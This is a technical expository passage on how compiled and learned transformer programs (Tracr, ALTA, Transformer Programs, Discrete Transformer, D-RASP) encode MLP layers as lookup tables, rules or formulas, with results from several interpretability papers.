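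The parity program's four variables have 16 combinations of values, so a full table would have 16 rows. `parity_left` affects the answer only if the left neighbour is done and the position itself is not. A Tracr programmer can leave a variable out of an operation, but cannot leave it out of only some rows. The parity program also needs no rule for when `parity_left` is 0, because `parity` then keeps its value.

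Four of the seven rules only clear variables. ALTA needs them because attention writes into the same dimensions again in the next layer, and would otherwise add the new value to the old one. Tracr avoids this problem by reserving separate dimensions. Any rule that changes a variable also has to specify the old value so that the hidden unit can subtract it. Overwriting a variable with K possible values can therefore take a separate rule for almost every old value.

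A programmer can specify the rules in two ways. The simpler way is to write the MLP function in Python, which ALTA runs on every combination of values to derive the rules. Large programs have too many combinations for this, so ALTA also lets the programmer generate the rules directly, with conditions only on the variables looked up so far. Shaw and colleagues say this almost always gives fewer rules, and they used it for all the hidden-unit counts they report. As with shortcuts in Tracr, it is mostly the programmer who works out which variables can be ignored.

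### A vocabulary of 10,000 words

Shaw and colleagues illustrate the saving with a function that tests whether a string is in a vocabulary. The string has N letters, each a categorical variable with K values, and the vocabulary contains V words. A naive table needs Kᴺ hidden units, while ALTA needs only V rules. With strings of 10 letters from an alphabet of 26 and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the table has 26¹⁰ rows, about 1.4 × 10¹⁴, which is about 14 billion times the number of ALTA rules.

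The rule for "lighthouse" has 11 conditions, ten for the letters and one for the old value of the output variable, which starts as "unknown". Its constant is −10. The string "lighthouse" gives 11 − 10 = 1 and changes the output to "known". The string "lighthorse" differs in one letter and gives 10 − 10 = 0. If a string is not in the vocabulary, no rule applies and the output stays "unknown", so the remaining 1.4 × 10¹⁴ strings need no hidden units.

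A careful Tracr programmer could also avoid most of the table by having the intermediate variables record which beginning of a vocabulary word the letters so far match, if any, instead of the letters themselves. There are at most 10,000 such beginnings of each length, plus a value for "no match", so each new letter takes a table with at most 10,001 × 26 rows. All nine tables together have at most about 1.8 million rows. This is far fewer than 10¹⁴, but still about 180 times the number of ALTA's rules, and it takes nine MLP layers instead of one. Tracr needs the extra rows because each table must list every letter after every beginning, including letters that lead to no word.

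### Large programs with few rules

Shaw and colleagues' largest example is a program for SCAN, a set of tasks in which a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions such as JUMP JUMP. The program first parses the command. It moves words onto a stack one at a time, and whenever the top items match a grammar rule, it replaces them with a single symbol. For "jump twice", it puts "jump" on the stack and replaces it with a phrase symbol. It then adds "twice" and replaces that symbol and "twice" with a single phrase symbol. Each replacement adds a node to a tree, and after parsing, the program walks through the tree to write out the actions.

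The program's variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations, but the compiled transformer has fewer than 2,000 hidden units in its MLP layer. The stack, the tree and the remaining input are spread over extra positions in the sequence, and attention fetches the parts needed for the next step. During parsing, the MLP function matches grammar rules against only the next word and the top three stack symbols. Both the program and the compiled model get every example in the SCAN dataset right.

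Keeping the MLP layer small requires a deep transformer, with up to 512 layers for the longest examples. Because these layers share their weights, the transformer stores fewer than 2,000 hidden units. An ordinary transformer, with separate weights in each layer, would need 512 copies, or up to about a million hidden units. Shaw and colleagues think that programs with fewer layers probably exist. The transformers they trained on SCAN did not find the compiled program. These transformers fitted the training examples with as few as two layers, but none scored above 13% on the hardest test sets, and adding layers did not help.

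ALTA's program for adding two whole numbers has 884 rules. It works through the digits from right to left and tracks the carry, so it needs two more layers than the longer number has digits. The compiled model made no mistakes on test pairs with up to 50 digits. A single table of all pairs of 50-digit numbers would have about 10¹⁰⁰ rows.

The choice of variables matters as much as the rules. Shaw and colleagues also wrote an interpreter for SUBLEQ, a programming language whose only instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps to a new place if the result is zero or negative. The interpreter's variables hold whole numbers instead of digits, and ALTA has to treat each combination as a separate case. The number of rules therefore grows as N³, where N is the number of values a memory cell can hold. In an earlier construction by Giannou and others (2023), for a more restricted version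 of the language, the number of hidden units grows only with log N. With 1,000 possible values, N³ is a billion, while log₂ N is about 10. ALTA's rules can't take advantage of the regularity of subtraction, because a rule can do that only if it can ignore some variable, and the difference between two whole numbers depends on both.

### Compressing the residual stream

Lindner and colleagues tried to shrink Tracr models after compiling them. They added a single matrix that maps between the D dimensions of a model's residual stream and a smaller number of dimensions, d. Every layer uses this matrix to read from and write to the smaller stream. They froze all other weights and trained only the matrix. The training objective gave equal weight to matching the original model's output and matching the output of each of its layers.

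For `frac_prevs`, Lindner and colleagues could reduce the residual stream from 14 dimensions to 6 without making the model noticeably worse. With fewer than 6, it began to fail. Because they knew what each original dimension meant, they could check how the matrix had compressed them. With 8 dimensions, it had dropped those for the tokens "a", "b" and "c", which the program does not need. The dimension for "x" and the variables `is_x` and `frac_prevs` mostly stayed separate, although "x" and `is_x` overlapped somewhat, which makes sense because they carry nearly the same information. Principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most, did not separate the useful variables from the useless ones in this way.

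The matrix stored the position indices in overlapping directions. This is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions. It works here because each token has only one position, so the features never occur together. For example, three values that would need three dimensions as one-hot vectors can fit in two if their directions are 120 degrees apart. To read them, the model takes the dot product of the stored vector with each value's direction. This gives 1 for the stored value and −0.5 for the other two, and a ReLU turns the −0.5 into 0.

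Superposition is harder to combine with Tracr's two-input tables, which rely on exact one-hot vectors. Even a small overlap between vectors can partly activate the wrong row. The compression also doesn't reduce the number of hidden units, because it freezes the tables. For `frac_prevs`, each hidden unit has 12 weights instead of 28, but a table with 100,000 rows would still have 100,000 hidden units.

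Compressing `sort_unique` had a less expected result. The compressed model sorted with almost perfect accuracy, but its layers produced different outputs from the original's. The average cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles, stayed at about 0.8. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the variable that holds each token's target position. Tracr had stored it as a one-hot vector, but the compressed model appeared to store it as a number along a single dimension.

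Lindner and colleagues hoped that compression would make compiled models more realistic while keeping the program known. But training changed how the model represented a variable, even with only one trainable matrix and an explicit penalty for changing the layer outputs. As a result, the compiler's labels no longer described the model exactly.

### Training ordinary weights to follow a program

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) wanted models with known programs for testing interpretability tools. They object to using Tracr models directly because most of the models' weights and activations are zero and none of their features are in superposition. Compressing the models with a linear map does not solve this, because components that were entirely zero stay zero. They therefore trained a new transformer, using the compiled model only as a guide.

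Their training method relies on swapping activations between inputs. For example, the program `frac_prevs` outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2 on "xacx". If the Tracr model runs on "xacx" but the output of the MLP layer that computes `is_x` is replaced with its output on "cxxa", the attention head averages 0, 1, 1, 0 instead of 1, 0, 0, 1, and the model outputs 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. The new transformer has to give the same result when the corresponding MLP layer undergoes the same swap. If it does so for many input pairs, that layer must carry the information in `is_x`.

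An earlier form of this training, by Geiger and others, swapped the activations only of components with a counterpart in the program. Gupta and colleagues found that other components could then also influence the output. Their version, Strict Interchange Intervention Training, swaps the activations of these other components too and penalises any change in the output. They used it to train 86 models, of which 85 follow Tracr programs and one follows a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers had proposed for the language model GPT-2.

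In the new model for `frac_prevs`, the output weights of the first MLP layer have nearly the same distribution as in an ordinarily trained transformer, while almost all of these weights in Tracr's model are zero. Gupta and colleagues also used an automatic tool to remove components rated as unimportant from models of 11 randomly chosen programs. The resulting changes in the new models' accuracy were closer to those in ordinarily trained models than the changes in Tracr's models were.

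There is some doubt about how faithfully the models follow their programs. In the 16 models that Gupta and colleagues examined most closely, swapping the activations of a component outside the program changed the output in at most 9% of cases, and usually in none. Replacing the activations with zeros had larger effects. In one model, doing this to the median component outside the program changed the output 75% of the time. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the intended circuits may not be entirely accurate, but note that many researchers consider this test unreliable because the component may never normally produce a zero.

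The training treats each MLP layer as a single unit, so a trained layer may compute `is_x` correctly without containing anything like Tracr's table. Its width is four times the size of the residual stream, however many rows the compiled table has. The models are useful for testing whether a tool can find the layer that computes a variable, but their hidden units have no known meaning. Gupta and colleagues consider the models unsuitable for studying superposition because they are small and each carries out only one task.

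Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, used the same technique to produce models that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. A full table would have 10¹⁰ rows, and a list of rules for only the correct lists would still need 10!, or 3,628,800. They instead wrote six RASP programs, four that sort the list first and two that count, and trained 100 transformers with varying architectures and weights to follow each program. All 600 were at least 96% accurate.

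They then tested whether a model's internal vectors show which program it follows. Their score is high when two models are as similar to each other as to other versions of themselves, allowing for linear transformations of the vectors. Pairs of models that followed the same program scored high, pairs that followed different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs in which one model sorted and the other counted averaged 0.01. A program's general method can therefore remain visible in a model's vectors even when the model's weights look nothing like compiled ones.

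### When every entry is an exception

Transition rules shorten a table by skipping cases in which nothing changes and leaving out variables that do not matter. Neither method helps much if the table has no pattern. Suppose x and y have ten values each, and each of the 100 pairs has one of ten answers, chosen at random. The most common answer might occur about 15 times, so making it the default leaves about 85 rules. A rule for a given value of y can leave out x only if all ten entries for that value agree, and the chance of this is one in a billion.

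ALTA cannot take advantage of a pattern with a single exception either. If nine of the ten entries for some y have the same answer, a general rule and a separate rule for the exception would both apply to the exception, and ALTA allows only one rule at a time to set a variable. The programmer has to write ten rules, as in the full table, or spread the work over two layers. The restriction comes from ALTA's format, since a hidden unit for the exception could subtract the general answer and add the correct one in the same layer.

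Parity has a simple description, but rules within a single layer shrink its table little. Flipping any bit changes the answer, so every rule must specify every bit. With 0 as the default, parity of 20 bits takes 524,288 rules, half as many as there are strings. The seven-rule program avoids this by handling one bit at a time. A single ReLU layer can also avoid it by adding up the bits first, which lets it compute the parity of 20 bits with 20 hidden units.

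No such method exists for a table of arbitrary facts. In a table of 10,000 athletes and their sports, knowing 9,999 of the sports does not determine the last. Rules can still remove many useless rows. With 1,000 first names and 1,000 surnames there are a million possible full names, but only the 10,000 that belong to athletes need rules. Each athlete still needs a separate rule unless their sport is the default, just as the vocabulary example needed a rule for every word but none for strings that are not words.

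This limit applies to rules of this kind, but not necessarily to hidden units in general. In the vocabulary example, each unit has 262 incoming weights, and its rule sets 251 of them to zero. A network that used all of its weights might store several entries per hidden unit, depending on how many parameters a fact requires.

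## How Transformer Programs learn their lookup tables

Tracr and ALTA start from a human-written program. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) starts from examples of a task instead. It trains a transformer by gradient descent, but restricts the architecture so that a script can convert the trained model into equivalent Python code. Ordinary transformers, which lack these restrictions, are much harder to decompile.

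### Named variables and gates

Every variable in a Transformer Program has a name and, as in Tracr, its own dimensions in the residual stream. On algorithmic tasks, a model starts with two categorical variables, `tokens` and `positions`. All categorical variables have the same number of possible values, k, so each takes up k dimensions. Each attention head or MLP appends a new variable and leaves the existing ones unchanged. The smallest model in the paper has two attention heads and k = 10, so its residual stream grows from 20 dimensions to 40.

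A gate selects the variable that a head or MLP reads. It is a one-hot vector π with one entry for each of the m variables available so far, and it fixes the whole matrix that reads from the residual stream:

W = [π₁I; π₂I; …; πₘI]

where I is the k × k identity matrix and the blocks stand on top of each other. If the variables are `tokens`, `positions` and the output of an earlier head, the gate (0, 1, 0) gives a matrix that copies out the k dimensions of `positions` and ignores the rest. Because the gate has a single 1, the finished model never reads a mixture of variables, and the code can refer to each input by name.

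A categorical attention head has three gates, two for the variables it compares and one for the variable it copies. It also has a matching rule that maps each value at the current position to the one value to look for elsewhere. The head attends to the closest match, or to the marker at the start of the sequence if nothing matches, so it always copies exactly one value. Tracr's tables also need exactly one value to be copied, but the programmer has to ensure this.

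Numerical heads sum a variable over all matching positions instead of averaging it. That variable is 1 everywhere unless it comes from an earlier numerical head, so a single head can compute `selector_width` by counting the matches, without the table that Tracr uses to turn an average back into a count.

Finally, a linear classifier with ordinary real-valued weights uses all the variables to compute a score for each possible answer. In their NeurIPS slides, Friedman and colleagues describe the model as a discrete feature extractor followed by a continuous classifier. Only the feature extractor resembles a RASP program.

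### Training with a falling temperature

Gradient descent works by small changes, and there is no small change between reading `tokens` and reading `positions`. Friedman and colleagues therefore give each option an adjustable score and let the model read a weighted mixture of the options during training. They compute the weights with Gumbel-Softmax, a method of Jang and others (2017):

yᵢ = exp((zᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((zⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

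Here zᵢ is the score of option i, gᵢ is random noise, and τ is the temperature. Suppose that after adding the noise, `tokens` has a score of 1.0 and `positions` has 0.4. The mixture then depends on the temperature as follows:

| Temperature | 3 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of `tokens` | 0.55 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Weight of `positions` | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

At a high temperature, the module reads a blend of both variables, so training can determine which would be more useful. At a low temperature, it reads almost only one. The noise occasionally makes the model try a lower-scoring option.

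The temperature starts at 3.0 and shrinks by the same factor at every step until it reaches 0.01, so it is about 0.17 halfway through training. The same process applies to the matching rules and to the choice of which position to attend to. After training, Friedman and colleagues keep only the highest-scoring option for each choice.

### The MLP module

Each layer of a Transformer Program contains several small MLP modules. A module reads ℓ variables, two in all the experiments, and outputs one new categorical variable. Its gates copy the inputs out of the residual stream, which for two categorical variables gives a vector u of 2k numbers. The module then computes

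z = one-hot(argmax f(u))

where f is an MLP with one hidden layer and k outputs. The largest output determines the value of the new variable.

The weights inside the MLP f can be any real numbers, but the module can still be written exactly as code because its two categorical inputs, with k possible values each, have only k² combinations. A script runs f on every combination and records the outputs in a lookup table. Tracr does the reverse, starting with a function and producing weights.

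The resulting lookup table describes what the module computes, but not how its hidden units compute it. Suppose a module has to compute a − b, where a and b are categorical variables with the values 0 to 15. Tracr would use 16 × 16 = 256 hidden units. In a Transformer Program, one is enough:

h = ReLU(a − b + 16)

A single hidden unit can compute h = a − b + 16 from one-hot vectors by giving the dimension for a = 9 a weight of 9, the dimension for b = 4 a weight of −4, and so on. Each possible answer c then gets the score 2c(h − 16) − c², which is highest when c equals a − b. For a = 9 and b = 4, h is 21, and the answers 4, 5 and 6 get scores of 24, 25 and 24. The extracted code would still list the pairs one by one, as it would if the module had 256 hidden units with one pair each. A small MLP can therefore produce a large table in a Transformer Program's code.

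Modules with numerical inputs work the same way, since a count is always a whole number within known bounds. If input sequences have at most 8 tokens, a head in the first layer can output 0 to 8. A later head that adds up these counts can output up to 64, so a module that reads two such counts has 65² = 4,225 possible input combinations. Each module reads either two categorical or two numerical variables, and the designer chooses which before training.

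### A table for the double histogram

One of the algorithmic tasks is the double histogram. For each token, the model has to output how many different tokens, including that one, occur as often as it does. In [1, 2, 2, 3], the tokens 1 and 3 both occur once and 2 occurs twice, so the output is [2, 1, 1, 2].

In one learned program, a numerical head counts how often each token occurs, and an MLP module reads the count. Friedman and colleagues print the module's code, which comes down to one line:

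```
label = 4 if count <= 1 else 0
```

Both of the module's gates had selected the same variable, so the table has one input instead of two. On the example, it gives:

| | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Output of the table | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Correct answer | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The outputs 4 and 0 are only labels that separate tokens that occur once from tokens that occur more often. The classifier's weights determine how each label affects the answer. A label of 0 raises the scores of the answers 1 and 2 and lowers those of larger answers. This is reasonable because the inputs have at most 8 tokens, so if one token occurs many times, another is unlikely to occur equally often. The table is a rule of thumb, and the model has to combine its output with other evidence to get the exact answer.

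A table in a program for checking two kinds of brackets looks more like something a programmer would write. An attention head copies the previous token, and an MLP module takes that token and the current one as input. The module outputs 13 if a left bracket is directly followed by a right bracket of the wrong kind, as in "(}", and one of three other labels otherwise. A head in the next layer attends to the label 13 and passes this information to later positions.

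The script shortens these tables by making the most common output the default, as in `else 0` above. It also removes branches that no input can reach. For the program that checks a single kind of bracket, these and similar steps cut the code from 9,975 lines to 892.

### Why a module reads only two variables

As in Tracr, the number of rows grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For the variable sizes in the experiments, it is:

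| | k = 8 | k = 16 | k = 32 | k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ = 2 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| ℓ = 3 | 512 | 4,096 | 32,768 | 262,144 |
| ℓ = 4 | 4,096 | 65,536 | about 1 million | about 17 million |

The MLP need not grow as fast as its lookup table, because f takes only ℓk numbers as input. With k = 64, adding a third input raises that count from 128 to 192, but it multiplies the number of rows in the table by 64. A transformer would work without a limit on the inputs, but Friedman and colleagues explain that they restrict the modules so that the model can still be decompiled into readable code.

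The restriction also affects what a model can compute. Tracr computes a function of three variables through an intermediate variable with a separate value for every pair of values of two inputs. In a Transformer Program, every variable has only k values, so if k = 10, a module has to map the 100 pairs to 10 values. There are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ functions from three such variables to a fourth, but only 10¹⁰⁰ possible tables for one module. Computing an arbitrary function of three variables with MLP modules alone therefore takes at least about ten of them.

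### Fitting 10,000 words into small variables

If each word were a one-hot vector, a table with two words as input would have 100 million rows for a vocabulary of 10,000 words, too many to be useful. For tasks with real text, Friedman and colleagues instead describe each word by several categorical variables, whose values the model learns along with the rest of the program. Their best model for recognising names uses four variables with 32 values each. These allow 32⁴, or about a million, combinations, which is more than enough for 10,000 words. A module that reads two of the variables has a table with only 1,024 rows.

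Readers have to infer what a value means from the words that share it. One value of the fourth variable covers "Australia", "France", "Spain" and "England", while another covers "at", "In" and "Saturday". In the learned program, an attention head copies this variable from the previous word, and the classifier raises the score for a location if the copied value is the one shared by "at" and "In". Some groups are less consistent, such as the one that contains "Akram" along with "TORONTO", "BALTIMORE" and "BOSTON".

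A module that reads two of a word's four variables can distinguish at most 1,024 groups of words, so each group contains about ten words on average. The MLP modules therefore work with classes of words. Most of the model's information about individual words is in the embedding, which is itself a table with 10,000 rows and four entries per row.

### The results of 2023

Friedman and colleagues tested the method on the seven tasks that Weiss and colleagues used to illustrate RASP. The sequences had at most 16 tokens for the two bracket tasks and at most 8 for the others. For each task, they tried several model sizes, with five random initialisations per size, and reported the best model's per-token accuracy.

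| Task | Accuracy (%) | Lines of code after shortening |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string | 99.79 | 713 |
| Histogram (count each token) | 100.0 | 160 |
| Double histogram | 98.40 | 423 |
| Sort | 99.83 | 635 |
| Rank tokens by frequency | 75.69 | 666 |
| Check one kind of bracket | 99.30 | 892 |
| Check two kinds of bracket | 99.09 | 733 |

The learned programs differ considerably from handwritten ones. Weiss and colleagues could reverse or sort a string with two layers and one attention head, but the best learned models for these tasks have three layers with eight heads each. One sorting program relies on many small heuristics. For example, one of its heads attends to a 1 from positions near the beginning of the sequence and to a 4 from later positions, and the classifier adjusts the scores based on the result.

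Standard transformers did better on most tasks. The exceptions were the two histogram tasks, where the built-in counting may have helped the Transformer Programs. The gap widened as the tasks grew. With 16 different tokens and sequences of up to 16 tokens, it exceeded 50 percentage points in the hardest case.

Transformer Programs and standard transformers performed more similarly on real text. In named entity recognition, the models had to find the names of people, organisations, places and other things in news articles. Performance is usually measured by F1, which combines the share of reported names that are correct with the share of actual names that the model finds. The Transformer Program scored 76.1, a standard transformer 70.5, and a baseline that gives each word its most frequent label 66.2. Both transformers were small and, apart from their initial word vectors, learned only from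 the training set.

In text classification, the results were nearly level:

| Accuracy (%) | Word counts only | Standard transformer | Transformer Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question | 74.8 | 88.6 | 85.6 |
| Film reviews | 77.8 | 77.2 | 77.9 |
| Subjective or objective | 92.6 | 92.3 | 93.0 |
| News topic | 89.6 | 91.7 | 90.8 |

A model that only counts words did about as well as the Transformer Program at classifying film reviews and detecting subjectivity, so these two tasks are weak tests of whether a program has learned to use context. Classifying questions by type is a better test. On that task, the Transformer Program scored almost 11 points higher than the word-counting model and 3 points lower than the standard transformer.

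### Attention is harder to learn than the table

Friedman and colleagues could have written a perfect Transformer Program by hand for several tasks where training did not produce one, so the failures come at least partly from training. To find out which part is hard to learn, they set some components of a two-layer model to a known solution before training it to reverse strings of up to 16 tokens.

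In this solution, the first attention head finds the length of the string. An MLP module subtracts the current position from it, and the second head copies the token at the resulting position. The weights inside the MLP module and those of the final classifier always started at random. Friedman and colleagues set the gates and matching rules in advance, except for those named in each row:

| Component left random | Accuracy in three runs (%) |
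|---|---|
| None | 99.9, 99.9, 80.8 |
| Gates of the MLP module | 95.1, 94.1, 95.3 |
| Matching rule of the first head | 99.1, 83.9, 78.2 |
| Gates of the first head | 35.5, 44.1, 41.8 |
| Matching rule of the second head | 37.9, 40.3, 18.5 |
| Gates of the second head | 17.1, 13.7, 20.2 |
| All of these | 23.2, 23.6, 24.1 |

When the attention heads started with the correct settings, the models learned the 256-row subtraction table and mostly also learned which variables it should read. Friedman and colleagues write that training fails if even one attention component starts at random. Their results are slightly better than that, since starting the first head's matching rule at random made little difference. The obstacle was clearly not learning the table, which a module can do fairly easily once attention delivers the right inputs.

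### The audit of 2026

Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, examined the method again in October 2026. They trained 2,160 baseline models on nine tasks, with 48 model sizes per task and five random initialisations for each size. Besides the accuracy per token they measured sequence accuracy, which counts an answer only if every token in it is correct. The best models for the histogram and for sorting scored 100% on both measures. On the other tasks, the best models scored as follows:

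| Task | Token accuracy (%) | Sequence accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 75.12 | 2.73 |
| Frequency ranking | 82.89 | 16.45 |
| Addition with position hints | 91.52 | 39.66 |
| Two kinds of bracket | 99.35 | 95.75 |
| Double histogram | 98.41 | 97.45 |
| One kind of bracket | 99.89 | 98.60 |
| Reversal | 99.96 | 99.79 |

The program for frequency ranking gets most tokens right but only about one full sequence in six. These results are from the best models, and results depend heavily on the random initialisation. On the double histogram task, sequence accuracy ranged from 32.0% to 97.5% across five initialisations, and on addition three of the five scored zero.

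A program can score perfectly on a test set and still contain an error. When the input consists of seven 4s, the histogram program correctly counts seven but answers six. Its training data contained no example with the answer seven, so the classifier had no label for it. Lee and colleagues then tested a similar model on all 335,922 possible inputs and found 42 errors, all on inputs in which some token occurs six or seven times. After they added more such examples to the training data, all five retrained models passed the exhaustive test. The lookup tables are possible because the inputs are finite, which also makes it possible, at least for short sequences, to prove a model correct by testing every input.

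A model can lose much of its accuracy when it is made discrete. One addition model had a sequence accuracy of 90.50% at epoch 71, while it could still use mixtures. The program that Lee and colleagues extracted from it at that point got only 14.16% of the answers right. The first score also requires correct filler tokens after the answer, while the second checks only the digits. This difference doesn't explain the drop, because the digits-only score can't be lower for the same outputs. The temperature was probably still well above 1 at that stage, and the later parts of the model had learned to work with mixtures that the program no longer provides.

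Waiting for the temperature to fall helped only partly, as the same model ended training at 56.12%. On the double histogram, with improved training data, all five initialisations exceeded 99.89% at some point, but their final programs scored 32.01%, 92.10%, 77.28%, 96.90% and 100%.

Lee and colleagues also wrote programs by hand to see what the architecture can express. Their program for frequency ranking has only two layers. Attention computes how often each token occurs and where it first occurs, and a lookup table maps these values to the answer. The table has to read far more than two variables at once, and its size grows roughly as Nⱽ, where N is the length of the sequence and V the number of different tokens. It has about 262,000 rows when N = 8 and V = 6, and about 2 × 10¹⁹ when N = V = 16.

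This is partly because an attention head's rule can match only one value at a time, so the head cannot directly select all positions before the current one or all tokens with a smaller count. Lee and colleagues do not claim that their construction is the smallest. A program with more layers could presumably compare the counts in pairs, using only small tables, and then combine the results.

The learned ranking programs are also hard to read. The two that Lee and colleagues studied most closely have 2,145 and 2,022 lines, and each contains 64 attention heads and 32 MLP modules. They traced the shorter path from a single error back to its cause. On [1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4], the longer program should answer [4, 3, 1] but answers [4, 4, 1]. One of its heads correctly counts four 4s, and the classifier multiplies this count by its learned weights:

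| Score at the second position | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All other contributions | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| Contribution of the count | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

Without the count, the correct answer would have been narrowly ahead. This explains the mistake on one input, but Lee and colleagues could not recover the full algorithm of either program. Every table and matching rule is readable on its own, but the whole is hard to follow because 96 of them feed into each other and into a classifier that weights their outputs with real numbers.

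### Adaptive Transformer Programs

In *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025) try to improve the training and the attention heads. They keep the lookup table, and their MLP modules still read two variables. During training, their models gradually switch from Gumbel-Softmax to a variant that gives most options a weight of exactly zero. The categorical heads can mix the strict matching rule with a continuous score, and the numerical heads add information about position to the values they sum.

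In their experiments, accuracy rose from 66.78% to 91.81% on the double histogram task and from 76.44% to 80.80% on frequency ranking. The ranking program also shrank from 1,334 lines to 894. But the double histogram baseline comes from their own run of the original method, and Friedman and colleagues reported 98.40% for that method on the same task. When Lee and colleagues implemented the changes themselves and tested them on frequency ranking, average token accuracy fell from 81.78% to 64.98%.

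The new numerical heads could also make the tables larger. Friedman and colleagues had warned that with learnable numerical variables, it might be impossible to list all the inputs of an MLP module. A count over 8 positions has nine possible values. If each position contributes a different number, the sum depends on which positions match, so it can have up to 2⁸ = 256 values. A table for two such sums would have up to 65,536 rows, compared with 81 for two counts.

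### Formulas in the Discrete Transformer

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, replace the lookup table with a formula. Every variable in their Discrete Transformer is a single real number. Each MLP module reads two variables through gates like those of a Transformer Program and outputs another number. After training, they use symbolic regression to search for a short formula that reproduces the module's outputs from its inputs.

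One task is to decide whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1. A lookup table for this has four rows. The extracted formula, after simplification, is

y = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

which gives 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ. Only the product requires an MLP module, since the classifier at the end can add up the rest. The formula is no shorter than the table here, but for large numbers or fractions it can replace a table that would be huge or infinite. In five tasks, such as computing a moving average, the variables can take any real value, so no complete table exists.

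On 20 of the 24 tasks with whole numbers, the extracted programs were correct on the entire test set. Their accuracy was only 2% on one physics task and 67% on a task about division by 3. The search fits a formula to a sample of inputs and outputs, so a formula that fits the sample may not match the module on other inputs. Lookup tables avoid this problem because the script tries every possible input.

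Zhang and colleagues also keep the number of inputs small, but for a different reason than Friedman and colleagues. More inputs give the search more possible formulas to consider. A small model needed modules with three inputs rather than two to compute the parity of the last three bits. But on addition modulo 3, going from two inputs to four made the error about ten times larger.

A formula is useful only if the function has a pattern that the available operations can express. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks that these operations could not express, such as recognising palindromes. A formula helps even less with a table of 10 × 10 random answers, which ALTA's rules could hardly shorten either. A polynomial can reproduce the table, but it will generally need 100 coefficients, one for each answer.

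## What trained MLP layers compute on algorithmic tasks

The MLP layers in Transformer Programs and in models compiled by Tracr or ALTA can always be written out as tables, but those in ordinary transformers may or may not come to work like tables during training.

Any function with finitely many inputs can be written as a table, so writing a layer's function as one reveals little about how the layer works. But if a layer does work like a table, researchers should be able to find that its entries are independent, so that training on some of them leaves the others undetermined. They should also find that the layer needs more hidden units as the number of entries grows, at least if each unit handles one entry, as in Tracr.

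### Parity and the missing rows

Shaw and colleagues tested the first property on parity. They trained transformers on strings of up to 20 bits and tested them on strings of 21 to 40 bits. Some of these longer strings contain more ones than any training string, while others contain few ones.

The ALTA paper interprets the results using three ALTA programs written for the task. Two move along the string one bit per layer, like the seven-rule program described earlier, but one finds the neighbouring bit by absolute position and the other by relative position. The third, Sum + Modulo, uses attention to count the ones and an MLP layer to look up whether the count is odd.

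All three programs are correct on every test string. Shaw and colleagues then deleted every rule and condition whose removal changes no prediction on the training set. The reduced Sum + Modulo program has no rules for counts above 20, so it still handles a 30-bit string with 12 ones but fails if 24 of the bits are ones. The reduced program with absolute positions fails on all longer strings because it lacks the later positions, while the one with relative positions works at any length.

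They also proved that if a program still contains something the training data do not require, some of its compiled MLP weights can change without making the training objective worse. If the program has been reduced until nothing in it is superfluous, changing any single weight slightly makes the objective worse. Training could therefore settle on a reduced program, though it may never reach one.

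In one experiment, Shaw and colleagues trained only the MLP layer, on the values of the program's variables before and after each step. For all three programs, the trained models succeeded and failed on the same kinds of strings as the reduced programs. An MLP layer trained on the parity of counts up to 20 did not output the correct parity for 21.

The more important experiment used ordinary training, with only the strings and their correct answers. Shaw and colleagues tried several transformer variants, and all behaved like the reduced Sum + Modulo program. The variants had some success on longer strings, but not on strings with more ones than they had seen in training. The reduced program has 31 rules, while the one with relative positions has only seven. Training seems to have favoured the program with the fewest layers over the one with the fewest rules.

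A table with missing rows would fail this way, but so would other kinds of layer. For instance, a ReLU layer that reads the count as a single number cannot alternate between odd and even indefinitely, for the same reason that it cannot test every number for primality. Parity is also an extreme case because neighbouring counts always have opposite answers, so a layer gains nothing by treating similar inputs alike.

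### How D-RASP treats an MLP layer

Huang and colleagues examined a wider range of tasks. They trained small GPT-2-style transformers, without special restrictions, on inputs of up to 50 tokens, and then tried to decompile them into D-RASP. The first step translates the model exactly, provided that its layer normalisation, which rescales the vector at each position, can be replaced with a linear map.

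The translation turns each MLP layer into an elementwise operation whose function is the trained MLP itself. D-RASP allows this because, like RASP, it accepts any function in an elementwise operation. At this stage the program explains nothing about the MLP layer. It can also be very long, with 16,201,616 lines for a model with four layers and four heads per layer.

Huang and colleagues then remove every part of the program that has little effect on the model's predictions. For the task of finding the most frequent token in a string, this reduces the 16 million lines to three. A one-layer model trained on the same task gives an equivalent three-line program.

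If an MLP layer still reads several variables after pruning, they try to split it:

f(v₁, v₂, …, vₛ) ≈ f₁(v₁) + f₂(v₂) + … + fₛ(vₛ)

Each function on the right is a new MLP with only one input. As with Tracr's 3 by 4 table, some functions cannot be written as a sum of separate contributions, so splitting works only if the layer did not need to combine its variables. In the final programs, 88% of the elementwise operations read a single variable. A single variable can still be a long vector, such as the share of each token in the text so far, and the function can combine the vector's entries in any way.

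Next, they try to replace each function with a primitive, a simple operation from a fixed library. One primitive leaves its input unchanged, another puts a 1 at the largest entry and 0 elsewhere, and a third tests whether any entry exceeds a threshold. For functions of several variables, another primitive gives every combination of values its own dimension, much like the hidden units in Tracr's two-input tables.

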